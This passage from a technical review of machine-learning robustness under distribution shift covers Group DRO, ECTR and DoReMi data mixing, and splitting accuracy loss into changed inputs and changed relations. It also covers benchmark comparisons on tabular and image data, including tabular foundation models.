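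Training on whichever group is currently worst makes the updates unstable. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes it gradually. Writing $\ell_g$ for the current loss on group $g$, each step updates the weights and then the model:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\,\ell_h}},\qquad
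\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta\,\ell_g(\theta).$$

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step with $\eta=0.1$ changes the weights to 47.5% and 52.5%. After ten steps with the same losses, the weights are 27% and 73%. For convex losses, the error of the averaged model falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

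Like other sample weights, Group DRO's weights lose their effect once a network fits every training sample, so the method needs a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | Ordinary training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
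| Strong penalty | Ordinary training | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Ordinary training | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. It made ordinary training worse, because a model that cannot fit all the data misclassifies the smallest group first. On Waterbirds under this penalty, the model from ordinary training classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for the Group DRO model. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help.

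The model still overfits small groups more, so the researchers also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

In one comparison, sampling all groups equally often gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, while Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. The later tests of simple balancing found a clear advantage for Group DRO only on MultiNLI. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. Such weights may not exist for neural networks.

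### Reweighting the tail within each environment

Group DRO treats all samples in a group alike. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, do the reverse: they fix the weight of each environment and let an adversary look for hard samples inside it. Their method, ECTR, combines this with a penalty that favours models suited to all environments at once, and computes the penalty on the same weighted data. A further term keeps the weights from concentrating. With the losses held fixed and the invariance penalty left out, the best weights within an environment would be

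$$w_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\beta}.$$

For the five losses in the earlier table, the largest weight is 3.19 at $\beta=1$ and 1.36 at $\beta=5$.

ECTR needs environment labels, or auxiliary variables from which to infer them, so it does not solve the problem of a single unlabelled environment. Poor auxiliary information can also make its predictions less accurate. In a house-price task, ECTR inferred the environments from construction year, and shuffling the years raised its squared error from 0.408 to 0.512.

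The gains over its closest predecessor are mostly small. With known environments, worst-case accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.6% on CelebA and from 81.1% to 81.3% on Adult. Both gains are within the variation between runs. With inferred environments, the gain on CelebA was larger, from 66.4% to 71.2%.

The tests with wrong labels are more informative about DRO in general. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of CelebA's training labels, CVaR gave the corrupted samples twice their proportionate share of the weight, while ECTR gave them almost exactly their share. Worst-environment accuracy was 46.2% with CVaR, 50.3% with equal weights and 51.5% with ECTR. At 20% corruption, the three accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

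### DoReMi and the mixture of pretraining text

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a larger scale. They train on text from many sources, or *domains*, such as web pages, books and code, and have to decide how much of each to include before they know every use of the model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use Group DRO to choose the proportions:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
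2. Train a second small model with Group DRO, treating each domain as a group and using its *excess loss*, the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over this training run, and train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

Some text is hard for any model to predict, and plain worst-case training would give it a lot of weight without much benefit. Subtracting the reference loss shifts weight towards domains where the second model can still improve. The weights follow the exponential update above, with excess loss in place of loss. Negative excess losses are set to zero, and a small uniform share is mixed into the weights.

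Xie and colleagues used DoReMi with two models of 280 million parameters to set the data mixture for a model of 8 billion, which added 8% to the compute needed for training. On The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, the new mixture raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points over the default mixture. The model needed 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the default mixture reached in 200,000. It also predicted text better in all 22 domains, although DoReMi had sharply reduced the share of many of them. Scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% of the mixture to 0.4%, while general web text rose from 11% to 61%.

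DoReMi's weights depended on the size of the small models used to choose them. With one-billion-parameter models, it favoured a different web collection, and the large model improved less. On another dataset with fewer domains, one round of DoReMi did no better than weighting the domains equally. A second round, starting from the weights of the first, matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

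DoReMi also keeps only the domain weights and discards the robust model, so the DRO guarantee does not carry over to the large model. The quality of the mixture has to be tested empirically.

### Learned mixtures against simple ones

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, 2025) compared DoReMi with simple mixtures under equal conditions, on a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens (word pieces). They ran DoReMi from three starting mixtures. The table gives average ranks among 15 methods at the largest scale they tested, where 1 is best. The first figure is for training with more text than the model can use, and the second is for training that has to repeat some text.

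| Starting mixture | Used as it is | After DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.5 / 10.5 | 10.3 / 15.0 |
| Shares proportional to size | 10.4 / 5.6 | 13.7 / 10.2 |
| Hand-tuned shares from the OLMo project | 9.5 / 5.4 | 12.2 / 9.1 |

In all six comparisons, DoReMi ranked below the mixture it started from. Among the methods that didn't estimate how useful the data was, UniMax did best, ranking 3.8 and 3.7. It takes almost no computation and makes the shares as equal as possible while limiting how often any text repeats. DoReMi has no such limit, which probably hurts it when text is scarce. *Aioli* (2024) had already reported that each of the existing mixing methods it tested did worse than equal shares on at least one dataset.

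*DataFlex* (2026) reports more favourable results for DoReMi. Training with DoReMi gave slightly better text prediction overall than training on a fixed mixture, and a higher score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, the best MMLU scores were about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so only the text-prediction result is useful evidence for DoReMi.

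In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) still count equal and proportional shares among the strong baselines. They find that learned mixtures often do better but need more compute and transfer poorly to other data and models.

Some developers now choose mixtures by training many small models on different fixed mixtures, fitting a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and picking the mixture with the best prediction. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which was used for the Olmo 3 language models. In a test with 64 domains, a version of it improved performance by about 12% over proportional shares. The method chooses a mixture for its predicted average score on 52 known tasks, whereas DoReMi tried to choose one without knowing what the model would be used for.

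## What tests on real shifts show

Researchers constructed most of the shifts described so far by pasting birds onto backgrounds, colouring digits or selecting samples with a known bias, so they could decide whether a method's assumptions held. They don't have this control when a model trained on data from California is used in Puerto Rico, and on such shifts the methods have seldom beaten ordinary training.

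### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Independence weights can correct only for changed inputs. How useful they could be therefore depends on how much of a real loss of accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating the two. The method needs some labelled test data, so it can explain a loss of accuracy only after it has happened.

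The relation is comparable only at inputs that occur in both environments. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, with input densities $p$ and $q$, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ in each. Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ with a density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only where both densities are. The loss then splits as follows:

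$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]={}&\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)-R_P(X)]}_{\text{changed relation}}\\
&+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]}_{\text{changed inputs}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model from the first section errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. Young patients make up 80% of the training data and half of the test hospital. Suppose the relation also changes, so that the model errs on 30% of old patients at the test hospital. Its error then rises from 8% to 17.5%. On the shared distribution, which is about 68% young and 32% old, the error is 9.76% under the training relation and 12.93% under the new one. The changed relation therefore accounts for 3.17 points of the 9.5-point increase, and the changed inputs account for the other 6.33.

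Other splits are possible. If we first give the model the new mix of patients and then the new relation, the inputs account for 4.5 points and the relation for 5. Cai and colleagues found that the choice of $S$ had little effect on their practical conclusions, but a share close to one half is weak evidence about which cause matters more.

They estimate the terms by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the two samples are equally large, each training case's weight is the classifier's probability that the case came from the test data, and each test case's weight is the probability that it came from the training data. These weights lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, whereas density ratios can be arbitrarily large.

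Cai and colleagues tried the method on American census data, predicting whether a person has a job. A random forest trained in West Virginia, without information on education, was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. A substantial part of the drop in accuracy came from a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, because education affects employment and was missing from the inputs. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

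They also trained models on samples with too many young people and tested them on the general population. When the training sample included nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%, and raising it to 73% required data on older people. When the sample included some older people, reweighting it to resemble the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Importance weighting can therefore work very well on real data if the training and test distributions overlap, the relation is stable and the test distribution is known.

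Learning new features can reduce one kind of accuracy loss but increase the other. DANN, a domain adaptation method, trains a network to produce features with the same distribution in the training and test data. Compared with ordinary training on satellite images, DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the feature distribution but more to changes in the relation between features and label, and its test accuracy was no better.

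### Real tables mostly change the relation

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets. Three come from the American census and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The paper compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

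The main analysis covers 169 pairs of training and test environments. Among the pairs where a tree ensemble lost more than 8 points of accuracy, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of cases and over 60% in 70% of cases.

The kind of shift depended on where the new data came from. Income models lost more than 5 points in 69 pairs of states, and a changed relation between inputs and outcome was the main cause in 67 of them. But when models trained on 2010 data predicted insurance coverage in the same state in later years, changed inputs were the main cause in all four pairs with a loss that large. Changed inputs were also the main cause in 13 of 18 such pairs for accident models from Florida and Minnesota.

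Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the pattern. A photograph of a bird contains nearly everything needed to identify it, while a census record leaves out most of what determines a person's income. If they are right, covariate shift is a more reasonable assumption for photographs, or for data from the same place a few years later, than for a table of personal data from a new region.

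Earlier benchmarks gave little sign of this problem. Researchers often trained on the largest demographic group in a dataset and tested on the smallest. Liu and colleagues checked five such tests and found that the trained model was close to the best one for the smallest group, so the relation had hardly changed.

### Balancing and worst-case training against tree ensembles

The standard method for tabular data is a tree ensemble such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Liu and colleagues combined it with independence weights from DWR and with several ways of balancing groups and classes. They used neural networks for worst-case training, which is hard to adapt to trees. They tried up to 200 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out training data.

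The table shows test accuracy in per cent for seven shifts. The second column gives the accuracy that the best XGBoost model lost, and the third gives the share of that loss due to the changed relation. The researchers created the last shift artificially by resampling Californians by age.

| Shift | Points lost | Changed relation | XGBoost | XGBoost, DWR weights | XGBoost, group weights | Neural network | Neural network, CVaR |
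|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| Address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 71.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 73.0 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 70.1 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 61.7 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
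| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 71.6 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Income, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 81.6 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.4 |

DWR weights never improved XGBoost by more than 0.4 points and made it up to 1.8 points worse. The theory gives no reason to expect a benefit where the relation between inputs and outcome changes, but the weights also didn't help in the last row, where only the inputs change. A likely reason is that trees can represent thresholds and products of inputs, which leaves much less misspecification to correct than in the linear models of the original DWR experiments.

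Group weights made almost no difference in the first five rows and helped slightly in the last two. CVaR scored 2.8 points higher than an ordinary neural network in Puerto Rico and 4.7 points lower in Louisiana. CVaR's high score in Hawaii may not reflect skill, because all five worst-case methods scored between 78.3% and 78.6% there, as they would if they nearly always predicted the more common answer.

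Every method in the table averages between 71.3% and 72.2% over the seven shifts. Plain logistic regression, which is not in the table, averages 72.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2024 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, that robust methods are no better than ordinary ones. They found that the underlying model and its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the uncertainty set.

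Knowledge about the new environment helped more than any of these methods. Liu and colleagues noticed that educated professionals accounted for much of the changed relation in Puerto Rico. Because Spanish predominates there, they added English proficiency to the inputs, which reduced XGBoost's loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same input made no significant difference for a model trained in California and tested in South Dakota. In another test, adding 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data helped more when the cases came from the group with the largest change than when they were chosen at random.

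Balancing has done better in tests with subgroups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 image, text and health-care datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The methods improved accuracy on the worst subgroup under some types of shift but not others. This fits the earlier results, in which group balancing helped more with the strong correlation in CelebA than with the mild one in MultiNLI. The paper also found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures.

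### Do causal inputs generalise better?

Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled a broader set of tasks. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction problems from finance, education, public policy, health care and civic participation, each with its own shift. No specialised method systematically beat ordinary training on them, according to Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

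Nastl and Hardt asked whether a model should use only the causes of the outcome as inputs. They used 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, and relied on medical and social research to sort the inputs by causal role. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because treatment for diabetes can also lead to weight gain. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of inputs and tested them in new domains.

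Models using all inputs were the most accurate in every task, in both the training domain and the new domain, up to statistical error. They also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models using only causal inputs in 7 of the 16 tasks. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such effects among their inputs, even though models using the effects alone did extremely badly there in two of the five. IRM and four other causal methods, which the researchers could run on eight tasks, never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs.

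This result is partly due to the small number of inputs in the causal sets. For predicting deaths in hospital, the strict set had 5 of the 7,491 inputs. In seven tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the majority outcome. But the wider sets of arguably causal inputs did not beat the full sets either, and almost none of the 500 random subsets that Nastl and Hardt tried for each task did. The one exception was a task about pupils' answers to exercises, where leaving out the skill that the exercise tests improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the answer is right.

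Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these datasets do not meet the conditions under which causal inputs should do better. Nastl and Hardt had classed place of birth and race as causal in the income task, but these were among the inputs whose relation with the outcome changed most. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded factors confounded the relation. Many of the non-causal inputs had hardly changed, so a model that ignored them lost useful information.

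The size of the change matters too. Machlanski and colleagues simulate an outcome of the form

$$Y=aX+s\,r+\varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is causal, $r$ stands for non-causal inputs, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $r$ and the noise both have variance 1 and are independent of $X$, a model with both inputs has a mean squared error of $1+(1-s)^2$ in the new environment, compared with $1+s^2$ for a model with $X$ alone. At $s=-1$ the errors are 5 and 2, so leaving out $r$ is clearly better. But leaving it out pays only when $s$ falls below one half. If the link merely weakens by a third, the model with both inputs still wins.

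Nastl and Hardt had already acknowledged possible confounding and found in their own simulations that causal inputs predict better only when the shift is strong. They also point out that causal effects vary between places. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. The reply is convincing as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't give developers a better way to choose inputs, because finding out which relations have changed requires labelled data from the new domain.

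When missing variables cause the change, removing inputs can make it worse. The census model had a problem in Maryland because its inputs did not include education. Removing an input makes most sense when someone has a specific reason to distrust it, such as a difference in how two hospitals record oxygen. Nastl and Hardt similarly name predicting hospital mortality across changes in the clinical information system as a task where causal methods may be useful.

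### Choosing settings without test data

A developer who tunes a stable prediction method on held-out training data can make its predictions less stable. In the three-variable example, the linear model with $V$ has an error of 0.36 on such data, and the model without it has an error of 1. Validation therefore selects the model that relies on the unstable variable, however much data there is. The same happens when the developer chooses between settings of one method, such as a weak and a strong balancing penalty.

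Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated the rule for selecting a model as part of the method in DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and three selection rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of the specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for Group DRO and 83.5% for IRM, according to *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). CORAL, which matches the features' statistics across the training sources, reached 86.2%.

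Accuracy in training predicts accuracy on test data well only for some shifts. Liu and colleagues plotted test accuracy against training accuracy for all their configurations. A straight line explained 84% of the variation in test accuracy when they changed only the age of the Californians. It explained 19% for the shift from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for accidents in Oregon.

Other rules that use only training data did not solve the problem in WhyShift. Liu and colleagues tried choosing settings by average accuracy, by accuracy on the worst subgroup and by the smallest difference between subgroups, and found no significant difference between the three. Choosing by accuracy on data from Puerto Rico substantially improved worst-case training and tree ensembles, so good settings were among those tried, but the rules that used only training data did not pick them.

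Yang and colleagues had more success with accuracy on the worst *class*, which was surprisingly effective and needs no group labels. This fits the results of LaBonte and colleagues on class balancing. For models trained on several environments, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that a measure of conditional independence was a better criterion than validation accuracy.

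A developer using independence weights could also weight the validation data. In the three-variable example, correct weights give the model with $V$ a validation error of 1.64 and the model without it an error of 1, so the developer would pick the stable model. But selecting by weighted validation error relies on the same assumptions as the weights and cannot test them. The two-world argument also applies to any selection rule that uses only training data, because such a rule is part of the training procedure and selects the same model in both worlds.

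### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the comparisons above are from 2024 or earlier and use models that are now old. Newer tests have changed the accuracy figures more than the ranking of methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still starts its evaluation from the premise that well-tuned ordinary training is strong.

A recent replication shows how much a reported advantage can depend on the baseline. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from several locations, earlier results gave ordinary training an accuracy of 46.1% and IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on the information in the network's features, 56.4%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both methods that scored 49.0% and 50.3%, reducing the advantage from 10.3 points to 1.3. In the paper's runs on OfficeHome, another image benchmark,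 IB-ERM scored 1.5 points lower than ordinary training.

Better pretrained models have brought much larger gains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports tests on PACS with features from CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and their captions. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on these features averaged 95.0% accuracy with one version of CLIP and 96.7% with another, about ten points above the DomainBed result. Adding information about each picture's style raised the 96.7% only to 96.8%, and the paper describes the gains for the largest models as marginal. PACS therefore leaves little room to show that a robust method helps. CLIP's pretraining data probably also included many drawings and cartoons, in which case the test styles are not new to the model.

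For tables, the main development is the *tabular foundation model*, which is pretrained on a huge number of datasets. It takes a labelled training table as context and predicts the outcomes for new rows without updating its parameters. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2, one of the best-known such models, on tasks that included WhyShift and TableShift. Its performance fell substantially when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. They recommend it for small datasets, balanced classes and covariate shift, but found that tree ensembles were still the best general choice.

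The theory predicts this, because covariate shift does little harm to a model close to the true relation. When the relation changes, the labelled table in the model's context still describes the old relation.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, including later versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. They report that AUROC fell by 0.3 to 6 points under shift. It fell most when models trained on children from one range of household poverty predicted lead poisoning in another, and least when models trained on voters elsewhere predicted turnout in the American South. Models that did better on the training distribution also tended to do better after the shift, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older models.

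Loza and colleagues did not test tree ensembles, so their results do not show whether the newest foundation models have overtaken tree ensembles under shift. Their comparison of pretraining data is also unreliable. For instance, they count TabFM among the models pretrained on real tables but describe its training data as synthetic. Both evaluations used the models as ordinary predictors, so it is unclear whether independence weights or worst-case training could improve them.

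A few labelled cases from the new environment may be more useful. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, wrote table rows as text and used a language model to convert them into inputs for a predictor. Across 7,650 pairs of environments, these inputs alone improved robustness inconsistently, but the resulting models adapted well with as few as 32 labelled cases from the new environment. A developer who cannot get labels before deployment may still be able to detect harmful shifts afterwards, a problem that *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses for tabular foundation models.
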